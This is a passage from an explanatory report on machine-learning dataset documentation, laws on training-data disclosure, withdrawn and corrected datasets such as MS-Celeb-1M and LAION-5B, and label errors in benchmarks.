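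Nearly every paper gave a name, description and creator, and more than 90 per cent discussed uses and limitations. Fewer than a quarter reported when the data was collected or how the creators dealt with missing values. The creators must have known these details at some point, but they become hard to recover once the team has dispersed. They would also have mattered to the wildlife project whose records lacked most poaching attacks.

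One dataset creator expressed to Orr and Crawford a fear that honesty about flaws leads to rejection. The high figure for limitations is some evidence against this, since almost all of these papers reported at least one. Their authors may still have chosen the least damaging limitations to report, and the count doesn't distinguish a serious warning from a routine sentence.

These percentages describe papers, so they are closer to an upper limit for Croissant files. If an author never copies the information from the paper into the file, software can't find it. The papers also describe popular datasets, whose creators document more than others do.

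### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main duty to disclose training data on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Since August 2025, they have had to publish a summary of their training data using a template from the EU's AI Office. They also need a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from some other documentation requirements but still have to publish the summary. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply. Lawmakers have postponed separate rules on data governance for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

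California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems that people in the state can use. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. It must include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed any of the data and whether they used synthetic data. They must post a summary again when they release a substantially modified system.

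Both laws apply to whoever releases the model. Someone who only creates or maintains a dataset has no duty under these provisions, and a correction to the dataset doesn't by itself require a new summary from developers who trained on the old version. The laws could still encourage documentation indirectly, because a developer that has to report whether its data contains personal information will find it easier to use a dataset whose creators have already answered that question. Creators who want large companies to use their data would then have a reason to document it, but doing so would not bring them any money.

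Hugging Face shows little sign of this so far. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched cards there about a month after the Commission gained its power to issue fines. Only 211 of 731,062 dataset cards, or about 3 in 10,000, referred to the AI Act in a relevant way. More than half of these had statements about compliance or responsibility, and most of the others used the Act as material, for example in collections of legal texts. Across models, datasets and applications, compliance statements were often just a sentence or two long. They tended to name who was responsible for compliance and seldom described how anyone had achieved it.

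One dataset card does show the indirect effect. It contains a review of the licences of several text collections, with a warning that under the AI Act and most companies' purchasing rules, an undocumented collection is unusable until someone audits it. Users also complained about missing licences in a few of the site's discussions. But one person started ten of the 15 discussions alleging a violation of the Act, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three of them.

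Regulation can also lead owners to retire old work. In a discussion on the site, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said they had deprecated the models partly to prepare for the AI Act. The owner of an old dataset faces a similar choice if documentation becomes compulsory. Withdrawing the data may take less work than finding out how someone collected it ten years ago. That could be a good result if the data has serious privacy problems, but it could also remove useful data whose creators have moved on.

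The search by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues shows that by September 2026 the Act had barely affected what people write on dataset cards. It can't show how many providers comply, because it would have missed anyone who followed the rules without naming the Act and companies that publish their summaries on their own websites.

### Documentation by language models

Software might write the documentation that dataset creators won't, and some of the work doesn't need a language model. Al Attrach and colleagues built Croissant Baker, which reads a dataset's files on the owner's computer and works out their structure. It processed a hospital collection of 366 files in about 32 seconds and produced valid Croissant files for 24 of 25 datasets from the 2025 NeurIPS track. For columns that appeared in both its output and the creators' own Croissant files, the data types matched 97.9 per cent of the time.

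This tool can't determine a dataset's description, licence, creators or preferred citation, so a person has to supply them. It also can't determine how the owner collected the data or which patients they left out. Al Attrach and colleagues say datasheets are still needed for that.

Language models can look for such information in papers. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, tested two models on 12 papers from scientific data journals. They compared the answers with descriptions they had written by hand. GPT-3.5 was right 81 per cent of the time overall and Flan-UL2 69 per cent, but accuracy depended heavily on the question:

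| Information | GPT-3.5: correct out of 12 | Flan-UL2: correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | 12 | 11 |
| Plans for deprecation | 12 | 9 |
| Maintenance | 11 | 8 |
| Bias | 10 | 9 |
| Where and when the data was collected | 5 | 5 |
| How the creators checked the labels | 5 | 4 |
| Licence | 1 | 3 |

The models did badly on licences because they confused the paper's licence with the dataset's. The high scores for maintenance and deprecation do not necessarily mean that the papers covered these subjects, because an answer also counted as correct if the model correctly reported that the paper contained nothing on the subject. A model could get a perfect score on deprecation even if none of the 12 papers had a plan for it.

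Arda and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026. A language model filled in the 30 Croissant fields for 102 papers, and 22 volunteers checked its answers against the text, with at least three ratings for each field. The researchers then compared 24 systems, mostly on 88 of these papers, using a scale from 0 to 1 that gave partial credit for nearly right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole paper at once, scored highest at 0.709, and the weakest system scored 0.391. Newer models may do better.

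Dividing the job of filling in Responsible AI fields from a paper among several AI agents, or into several steps, made the results worse. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a paper in one go, it left 2.4 per cent of the documented fields empty. The four more complicated systems missed between 10.9 and 14.8 per cent and cost more to run.

Of the volunteers' complaints about faulty draft answers, 43 per cent were about incomplete answers, 19.5 per cent about information in the wrong field, and fewer than 10 per cent about made-up content. The format itself caused some of the problems. Volunteers disagreed about whether the "publisher" field meant the site hosting the data, the conference or the authors' institution, and their agreement on that field was slightly worse than chance.

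A bigger obstacle is that much of the information isn't in the papers. In the 102 papers checked by people, 35.6 per cent of the Responsible AI fields should have been left blank because there was nothing to extract. Systems also did worse on sparsely documented papers, though paper length made no difference. Language models can move information from a paper into a structured file, where it is easier to find. But if nobody recorded whether the people in a set of photographs consented, a model can only leave the field blank or fill it with a guess.

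Image files also don't show why a company wanted the pictures, or the pay and working conditions of the people who labelled them. Miceli and colleagues' study of outsourcing firms showed that managers had some of this information and annotators had the rest. Collecting it requires asking both groups while they are still available.

### Whether cheaper writing solves the incentive problem

Basic documentation takes little time to write, even by hand. Al Attrach and colleagues estimate that writing a Croissant file manually takes 15 to 30 minutes, while building a dataset can take months. If creators skip such a short job, they probably expect to gain almost nothing from it or lack the information it requires. Automation shortens the job further but does little to address either reason.

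A full datasheet takes longer, but much of that time goes into gathering information. If a datasheet takes 20 hours, and 15 of those are spent asking annotators about difficult cases, looking up consent forms and counting missing records, a program that does all the writing saves five hours. Gebru and colleagues also didn't want creators to automate datasheets, because answering the questions is supposed to make them think about what they are doing and perhaps change it. Creators lose that opportunity if they approve a finished draft after release instead.

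Drafts still need checking, which again means paying for effort that nobody can see. In Arda and colleagues' project, 83.4 per cent of ratings judged the model's draft answer fully correct, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right most of the time. Even willing volunteers may lean towards what they are shown. When people checked drafts from a different model on ten of the papers, the ranking of systems stayed stable, but the final answers favoured whichever model had written the drafts.

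Easily generated text also makes documentation less informative about the people behind it. In 2023, a long and careful card was a sign that someone had spent time on the dataset, but a language model can now produce the same card for an abandoned upload. Audits that count completed headings will therefore show rapid improvement even though neither the data nor anyone's commitment to it has improved.

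Automation is more promising for keeping documentation up to date. After each correction, a steward can rerun a tool like Croissant Baker to get a new description of the files in seconds. That removes one recurring part of upkeep, which for a small table could be most of the paperwork. A language model could also draft a note on what changed between two versions, which the person who made the correction could check quickly.

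Conferences and platforms could deal with the remaining problem by verifying a few answers instead of asking for more. The maintenance answers in a datasheet are especially easy to test. A year after publication, a conference could send each listed contact a simple question about the data and publish the share who replied. At ten minutes per paper, this would take about 83 hours for the roughly 500 papers the NeurIPS track accepted in 2025. Authors would know in advance that someone might hold them to their promise to maintain the data, which isn't the case when they only have to complete a field.

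## Tracing datasets after they are corrected or withdrawn

Even a diligent steward can't reach people who downloaded the data years ago or got it from someone else, so a correction or withdrawal works only if users hear about it and act on it. Several researchers have checked whether they do by tracking datasets after their creators corrected or withdrew them.

### Two datasets that went offline in 2019

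In the most detailed of these studies, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan listed 54 datasets for recognising faces or people and studied three closely. Two of the three were the most cited of the listed datasets that their creators had withdrawn.

In 2016, Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs of "celebrities" collected without their consent. In 2019, researchers and journalists reported that many of these people were fairly ordinary citizens, and that companies tied to mass surveillance had used the data in research. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, consisted of video from Duke University's campus, which researchers used to test how well programs could follow people from one camera to the next. Both datasets went offline in April 2019. The third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 collection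 of news photographs, remained available.

Peng and colleagues used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to find papers that cited these datasets or their derivatives. They found 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW. From each list they sampled 20 per cent or 400 papers, whichever was fewer. One of the researchers then recorded which dataset or model each of the resulting 946 papers had used. Slightly under half had used any of them, which confirms that citations are a poor measure of use.

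In the samples, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times, mostly through derivatives:

| How the researchers got the data | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| A derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| A model already trained on the data | 26 | 0 |
| Total uses in the 2020 papers | 54 | 73 |

Since the samples covered a fifth of the papers, the full lists would contain about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC. Some of this research may have begun or been under review before April 2019. The number of people who stopped using the datasets is also unknown, because there is no way to tell how popular they would have been without the withdrawals. Still, hundreds of uses appeared in a single year after the originals were taken down.

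One derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC. Its makers cropped people out of the original video to create a test for a related task, recognising the same person in images from different cameras. The original included boxes marking where each person was, so they could apparently do this automatically and with little effort. DukeMTMC-ReID was still available after the original was gone, so someone who downloaded it in 2020 had no need to visit the original's website, which no longer existed.

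The creators of DukeMTMC apologised in the university's student newspaper for breaking the terms of their ethics approval by filming outdoors instead of indoors and by releasing the data without protections. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". Neither group asked people to stop using the data. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people trying to obtain the two datasets after they were withdrawn. One was from a student who needed DukeMTMC for a thesis because all the papers on the subject used it.

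### Trained models and lost licences

A trained model is the hardest kind of derivative to trace, because its users never handle the photographs it was trained on. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that had released models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing on the data or its derivatives. Only three of the repositories kept the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use.

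These 18 didn't necessarily break the licence, because it was unclear whether it covered trained models. When Microsoft took down the website, the licence disappeared too, so a developer who wanted to follow its terms would have had to find an archived copy. Developers on discussion sites suggested that many people don't try. One wrote that everyone assumes data licences don't apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and didn't investigate whether companies were using the 21 repositories' models in products.

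Derivatives can also improve on the original dataset. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, and five of them were cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, which had many labeling errors. Volunteers had done upkeep that Microsoft hadn't, which made the data more useful but also harder to withdraw after 2019.

### Why the counts are too low

Peng and colleagues treat all their figures as lower bounds. There is no systematic way to find a dataset's derivatives, and they kept finding more as they read the papers. Semantic Scholar doesn't cover every paper, and they made their lists of papers in December 2020, before it had added all of that year's work. When they repeated the search the following August, they found that the first list had undercounted 2020 papers for MS-Celeb-1M by 8 per cent. In 42 of 446 cases they couldn't work out which dataset a paper had used. The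 study also leaves out companies and hobbyists who used the data without publishing.

The counting was harder because none of the 38 original and derivative datasets the researchers examined had a DOI, and only six of 60 sampled papers gave an address for the data. A steward who wanted to warn users would have the same trouble tracing them, probably with less time than the researchers had.

A dataset can need a warning long after release even if nobody withdraws it, as LFW did. In 2010, the best program was right 84.5 per cent of the time on the easiest version of LFW's task, which was too poor for most products. By 2021 the figure was 99.9 per cent, and companies were using LFW to advertise face recognition systems. Three of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, 12 years after release, the website gained a disclaimer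 that good results on LFW don't make a program suitable for commercial use. A three-year commitment to maintain the dataset would have ended nine years before that.

Peng and colleagues want creators to keep watching how people use their data and to update the licence, documentation or access rules when necessary. Some dataset creators told them that a duty of stewardship could make creating datasets, which is already undervalued, even less attractive. Peng and colleagues accept this tension. Their suggestions for easing it include special conference tracks for datasets, and reviews of dataset proposals before anyone collects the data, so that creators know early whether the field will value the result.

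### Whether use has faded since

A later count seems more encouraging. In *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023) found only four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M as of 10 December 2022. They compared this with the earlier figure of 21 and concluded that the number of systems using withdrawn datasets was falling.

The two counts aren't comparable, however. Peng and colleagues looked for repositories that released any of six types of face recognition model commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Chen and colleagues searched for the dataset's name, first on GitHub and then on Google with the word "GitHub" added. This search could easily miss a repository that mentioned only the model, or a derivative such as MS1MV2. Their GitHub search found no machine learning system that used any of the withdrawn datasets, although 20 repositories with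 models trained on MS-Celeb-1M had been online the year before. It is more likely that the search missed most of them than that nearly all had disappeared. Checking the original 21 repositories again would have settled the question.

They also found that, of the 116 popular image-related GitHub projects that stated which datasets they used, six (about 5 per cent) used a withdrawn one. However, many other projects didn't name their data.

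### Six cases and a proposed procedure

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, compared what the creators of six datasets did after outsiders criticised them. Five of the datasets went offline, while ImageNet lost part of its contents:

| Dataset | Criticism | Explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (labelled photographs) | Offensive labels for people | 1,593 of 2,832 categories of people were potentially offensive | Removed more than 600,000 images in 2019; later blurred some faces |
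| Tiny Images (80 million very small pictures) | Slurs and offensive images | Pictures too small for anyone to find and remove all the offensive ones | Withdrew it in a public letter in 2020 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Photographs of private people without consent | Research challenge over, according to a statement to a newspaper | Deleted it without a notice |
| DukeMTMC | Breach of ethics rules | Apology in the student newspaper | Deleted it; website unreachable |
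| MegaFace (faces from the photo site Flickr) | Possible breach of an Illinois privacy law | Goals met and maintenance a burden | Stopped distributing it, with a notice |
| HRT Transgender (links to YouTube videos) | No consent from the people who made the videos | Only links, and access had ended three years earlier | Page missing |

Only the creators of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Such a request takes a paragraph to write, so a shortage of money can't explain why the others didn't make one. Fear of legal trouble is a more plausible reason, since a clear account of a dataset's faults could help someone sue. Luccioni and colleagues recognise this problem and would let creators be less specific about legal reasons.

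MegaFace is the one case in which the creators publicly gave upkeep as a reason for withdrawing the dataset, describing continued maintenance on their website as an administrative burden. They gave this explanation shortly after *The New York Times* had suggested that the dataset might break the law, so the burden may not have been the main reason. The two reasons could also be connected. Maintaining a dataset that carries a legal risk means dealing with lawyers and complaints as well as broken links, and a research group gets no extra credit for that work.

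Luccioni and colleagues think a planned withdrawal is better than poor maintenance when a grant ends or a team breaks up. They propose that creators publish a deprecation report with six parts:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and its likely effects
- a plan for ending access, telling users and dealing with derivatives
- a way to appeal
- a timetable
- rules on who may still see the data, for example to investigate harm it caused
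- a check by conferences that new papers don't use it

One report uses an invented dataset of six million faces as an example. The laboratory that released it emails everyone who downloaded it, allows 30 days for appeals and answers each within 15 days. It also asks another repository to replace its copy with a notice, and keeps one copy for approved researchers. The laboratory can contact users because it required a university email address for each download. Most open datasets have no such list of users. Creators who want to recall their data would have to require registration, which deters some users and takes work to administer.

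The second part of the proposal is a DOI for every dataset, which can lead to the deprecation report if the files are no longer available. Luccioni and colleagues cite research in which only about 3 per cent of computer vision datasets had a DOI. The third part is a central public registry of withdrawn datasets, where users could also report problems. Luccioni and colleagues would have a well-funded conference or professional society run the registry because it needs a lasting commitment.

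A deprecation report still wouldn't remove the data from models already trained on it, though a regulator can sometimes force a company to delete those models. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Ever to delete the pictures of users who had closed their accounts and the models it had developed with users' photographs. This worked because one known company held both the data and the models. It would be much harder with an open dataset that thousands of people had downloaded.

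### The missing registry

Nobody seems to have built the full registry that Luccioni and colleagues proposed. NeurIPS comes closest. In its code of ethics, it tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. It refers authors to a list of deprecated datasets, which it describes as only "some indication" of the known cases. The code doesn't require creators to report a withdrawal, and it has no appeals process.

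NeurIPS has adopted part of the proposed check on new papers. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) tell reviewers that submissions shouldn't use DukeMTMC-ReID, which had been taken down by then. Luccioni and her co-author Kate Crawford contributed to the guidelines. The rule covers the right dataset, since this derivative accounted for most of the use in 2020, but it doesn't stop authors from submitting the same paper to another conference or journal.

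According to *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* (Curty, 2025), science more broadly has no central directory of withdrawn datasets either. Retraction Watch, the main database of withdrawn papers, had four entries for supplementary material, and none was a dataset.

Curty searched Google's dataset search engine for data marked as retracted and found 13 real datasets in general and scientific repositories. All 13 pages had a notice, and 12 also had the retraction in the title. That is much better than the blank pages left by MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, and it suggests that a repository is a good place for a warning. However, the search could find only datasets already labelled as retracted, so it can't show how often repositories fail to label them. Only one repository blocked new downloads. In the five cases with enough information, the retraction came between 0 and 1,871 days (more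 than five years) after publication.

Papers With Code, the volunteer-built catalogue that Meta supported, partly filled the gap in machine learning. Longjohn and colleagues reproduce its page for Tiny Images, which included a warning that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". The catalogue also marked MS-Celeb-1M as deprecated, and Google's dataset search repeated the label.

The catalogue closed in July 2025 and its old addresses began to redirect to other sites, so people who followed links to these pages no longer saw the warning. Archived downloads of the catalogue survive, but a researcher would have to suspect a problem before looking there. The loss matters more for MS-Celeb-1M, because Microsoft had never posted a notice, than for Tiny Images, whose creators had put their letter on the dataset's own page. A registry of withdrawn datasets is a public good that someone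 has to maintain, and users may lose every warning at once if its only sponsor stops supporting it.

### Corrections without a scandal

Users are even less likely to hear about a correction when it fixes ordinary errors, because these don't attract journalists the way offensive labels and privacy violations do. A corrected version can remain available alongside the faulty one for years, as happened with German Credit.

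The variant copies of Iris, a table of flower measurements, show how small errors can affect research. Longjohn and colleagues print the conflicting rows. In one copy, the petals of the 90th flower are 5 centimetres long instead of 4, which makes it look more like a different species. Iris has only 150 flowers, so misclassifying this one lowers a program's accuracy by two thirds of a percentage point. That could decide which of two good programs appears better. The errors in the 35th and 38th flowers probably matter less, because their species has much smaller petals than the other two and is easy to recognise.

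The researchers who misread the last column of the BUPA Liver Disorders dataset got what a later paper called "meaningless results". A better description of the dataset can help future users, but it can't correct the papers already published. Others can still cite those papers' accuracy figures and compare their own results with them, and nobody is responsible for attaching a warning to each one.

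The correction to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular collections of small labelled pictures, was easy to adopt. Up to 10 per cent of the test pictures had duplicates among the training pictures, so a program could score well by memorizing them. The researchers who found this replaced the duplicates and released the result as ciFAIR. According to Luccioni and colleagues, others continued to use the original. This keeps their results comparable with earlier papers, but so would testing on both versions, which takes some extra computing.

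CIFAR, which is based on Tiny Images, stayed in use after that dataset was withdrawn by its creators. This may be reasonable, since a carefully chosen subset needn't contain the offensive pictures. But Luccioni and colleagues note that nobody systematically re-examines related datasets after a withdrawal, so users have to decide for themselves whether the reasons for it also apply to the dataset they are using.

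### Official corrections in training data

Language models are trained on text collections too large for anyone to read. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) tested whether three kinds of official corrections reach these collections: corrections to European Union laws, verified errata for internet technical standards, and retractions of scientific papers. All three are listed publicly, so the people who compile training data could look them up.

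Gracia preregistered every step, which means that he wrote down the method and his predictions before running it. For most steps he also fixed a pass mark in advance, typically that 27 of 30 randomly chosen cases had to be right. Six of these controls failed, four of them in the work summarised here:

| Corrections | Found in training data | Failed controls |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws, in a legal collection | 1,989 of 2,082 still in their wrong form | Search right in 24 of 30 cases; a changed version passed with 30 of 30 |
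| EU laws, on web pages | At least 124 of 1,764 wrong passages copied | Two attempts to estimate how common copies are; he counted confirmed copies instead |
| Internet standards, on web pages | At least 60 of 2,321 wrong passages copied | None |
| Retracted papers, in a scientific collection | About 12,200 papers, 79 per cent with no mention of the retraction | Matching right in 25 of 30 cases; a larger check found 145 of 150 right |

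The other two failures came when Gracia tried to study papers that cite retracted work. The scientific collection contained almost no reference lists, so he used a separate citation database. In that database, 212 of 397 retracted papers were cited a year or more after their retraction. He then tried to find out how the citing papers used the retracted results, but he could confirm only 24 of 32 citations, so he reported them as individual cases.

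The legal collection contains laws as first published. The EU issues corrections as separate documents, which the compilers apparently didn't include. That one decision, applied to thousands of laws, would explain the high figure of 95.5 per cent. The errors can still matter. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed something substantial, such as a figure, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding scope, the most debatable category, leaves 20. In one French text, employers have to keep records of working time for at least one year, when the correct period is two.

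The result for internet standards depends on which date Gracia uses for each correction. He counted web pages collected more than a month after someone reported the error. Under a stricter rule, based on the date of the entry's last update, only two of the 60 remain. That rule probably excludes too many, because a technical change in 2019 gave many old entries a new date.

Gracia also wrote 59 questions about serious errors in EU law and put them to five language models without providing any documents. More than half of the answers gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version, and 45 per cent of the rest gave the erroneous one. Models given both passages side by side chose the right one 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Once each passage had a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99 per cent of the time. The labels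 practically gave the answer away, but the result shows that a model can use a correction if someone supplies it.

The study doesn't link the models' mistakes to these particular collections. Gracia predicted that a model trained on the legal collection would favour the wrong passages more than the general model it was built from, but it didn't. An AI model made all the readings and judgements, and the only human reviewer was a law student, who looked at the examples and a few answers. Gracia paid for the study himself, and his company is developing the measuring tool he used, so he has a commercial interest in finding errors. He published the readings and listed every departure from his plan, so others can check the work.

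Retraction Watch lists the retracted papers in a form that software can read. Gracia counted only papers retracted before December 2022, and thousands of them still ended up in the scientific collection without a warning. A central registry of withdrawn datasets would therefore help only if someone checked new papers and training collections against it. These checks should take little work where the corrections are already machine-readable.

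### LAION-5B: a steward makes the repair

LAION, a German non-profit, withdrew its LAION-5B dataset, repaired it and released it again. The dataset holds only the web addresses and captions of images, and developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that some of the addresses led to images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 cases. LAION took the dataset offline that month.

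The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, a little over eight months later. LAION couldn't hire people to look through the pictures because viewing such material is a crime in many countries. Instead, child protection organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, supplied lists of web addresses and digital fingerprints of known images. LAION compared these with its records and removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead already. The lists don't cover images that nobody has reported, so the new version may still contain some.

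LAION, which depends on donations and research support, didn't publish the cost of the repair. Much of the expense never appeared in its budget because its partners had built their lists over many years for other purposes, with their own funding. A steward with a different problem, such as wrong medical labels, would have no ready-made list and would have to pay experts to find the errors.

LAION asked everyone to switch to the new version, and people with an old copy could compare the two and delete the links that LAION had removed. LAION couldn't make them do this, and it couldn't recall images that people had already downloaded. Models trained on the old data also remained available. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it the same week LAION released the new version. Runway described this as the planned retirement of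 models that it no longer actively maintained. Another user soon re-uploaded a copy.

LAION was under unusually strong pressure because anyone distributing the old list risked criminal prosecution, the press was following the case, and the dataset was famous enough to be worth saving. The faulty copies of Iris have never put anyone in legal danger, and a steward who tracked them all down could not expect press coverage or a publication.

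## Experiments on what better data and documentation achieve

Even if a correction reaches every user, it is worth paying for only if it improves their work. Researchers can measure this by changing a dataset or its documentation while keeping everything else the same. They have often done this for data but rarely for documentation.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine learning practitioners and students a task with several ethical problems built in. An imaginary chain of jewellery shops wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that about 89 per cent showed white people and 71 per cent men. Eleven people, picked at random, also received a datasheet stating that the photographs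 came from a website with mostly white, male users, and that the people in them hadn't necessarily consented. Participants had about 25 minutes to make a plan while thinking aloud, and then Boyd interviewed them.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of those seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. With groups this small, a gap at least this large in favour of the datasheet would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

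The difference almost disappeared in the interviews. By the end, all 12 people without a datasheet had named an ethical issue, five of them only after Boyd asked directly. A manager who asks that question at a project meeting might get much of the same benefit for less work. Few participants decided on their own what to do about the issues, which made decisions hard to compare. However, the four who considered replacing the dataset all had a datasheet. Nobody built a model, so the experiment can't show whether datasheets lead to fairer ones. Boyd notes that the sessions took place during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when people in both groups may have been unusually alert to racial bias.

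Later experiments have mostly looked at documentation for models, and they measured other outcomes. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads before and after the change with those of similar models that got no new card. This is a good way to test whether documentation attracts users, but downloads don't measure whether those users made fewer mistakes. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) tested a tool for writing model cards with 16 people, so its results are about people who write documentation, not those who read it.

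### When the reader is a program

The effect of documentation is easier to see in AI systems that read it, because researchers can remove it and run the same system again. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) used a language model to help work out which resident had set off each sensor in a shared home. The researchers then deleted the descriptions of the house and its sensors and replaced the sensors' names with arbitrary numbers, which made the sensors much like German Credit columns without their code table. When they retrained the model, nearly all the benefit of using a language model disappeared.

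In *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026), an AI agent had to choose the right tables from a large collection, and summaries prepared in advance improved its choices. Without the summaries, an agent with tools to inspect the data took many more steps, with little or no gain in accuracy. One written description could save every later agent from repeating the same search, so documentation becomes more valuable as more of its readers are programs. Both experiments test descriptions of what the data means, some of which software can produce cheaply, but not information about consent or missing groups of people.

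Good documentation for a whole collection can also hide a problem in one part of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a multi-country collection whose documentation is otherwise exemplary. In the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reader who relied on the documentation for the whole collection would trust the Kenyan labels too much.

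### Wrong labels in ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They first used confident learning, a method that takes a model's estimates of how likely each label is for each example and works out how often one class gets mistaken for another. It then flags the examples where the model's estimates most strongly favor a different label. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was reviewed. Northcutt and colleagues counted the existing label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

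On average, about half of the flagged labels and at least 3.3 per cent of all labels were wrong. The overall error rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to 10.12 per cent for QuickDraw, which contains quick sketches. In ImageNet it was about 6 per cent, or 2,916 of 50,000 pictures. When experts examined ImageNet pictures that the method hadn't flagged, they found problems with 16 per cent, which suggests that the full rate is closer to 20 per cent. But in more than half of the problem cases the picture matched two labels, so the original label wasn't simply wrong.

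Checking the flagged ImageNet pictures was cheap. Crowdworkers spent about five seconds on each picture, so five people checking all 5,440 would need about 38 hours in total, or roughly $450 at $12 an hour, not counting the researchers' time. Experts took 67 seconds per picture, so two of them checking all 50,000 pictures would need about 1,860 hours in total.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that correcting the labels left their ranking largely unchanged. The instability in the paper's title appears when they look only at the pictures whose labels they corrected. On those pictures, a large model called NASNet falls from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rises from last to first. Part of this reversal is unavoidable, because a model that chose the old label for a picture can't also have chosen the new one. The method for flagging possible label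 errors also relied on ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, and a label counted as correctable only if most workers preferred the one the method suggested. This may have favoured models similar to ResNet-50.

Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled pictures to imitate data with more labelling errors. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9 to 9 per cent. Correcting labels is therefore more likely to change which model someone should choose when errors are common.

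### Repairs to newer tests

Errors are common in many recent benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 25.7 per cent of the tasks, including unclear instructions, missing software and wrong answers. The rate was 13.2 per cent in mathematics and 42.2 per cent in AI safety. Some of the benchmarks came from the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track, so meeting its documentation rules hadn't prevented faulty tasks.

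When people reviewed 56 of the major problems the agent had reported, they fully agreed with 73 per cent. If that rate held for all its reports, the share of seriously faulty tasks would be closer to a fifth than a quarter. The agent also missed 7 of 21 errors that the maintainers of one coding benchmark had independently fixed. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores on two coding benchmarks by nearly 10 per cent and changed how some models ranked.

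Whether a repair changes a ranking depends on whether some systems agree with the errors more than others. Suppose two programs answer 100 questions, and the answer key is wrong for ten of them:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 sound questions | 80 | 78 |
| Matches the wrong key on the other ten | 2 | 6 |
| **Original score** | **82** | **84** |
| Gives the true answer on the other ten | 8 | 4 |
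| **Corrected score** | **88** | **82** |

BIRD tests whether a program can turn a question in plain English into a database query. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8 per cent of an official selection of its questions. One question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the official answer also counted kindergarten. Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems. Some systems moved as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from seventh to first, and its score rose from 62 to 81 per cent.

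The ranking on the uncorrected 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on all 1,534, but only 0.32 with the corrected ranking. The corrections therefore clearly changed the ranking on this sample, but with so few questions, the exact order could differ on a fully corrected test.

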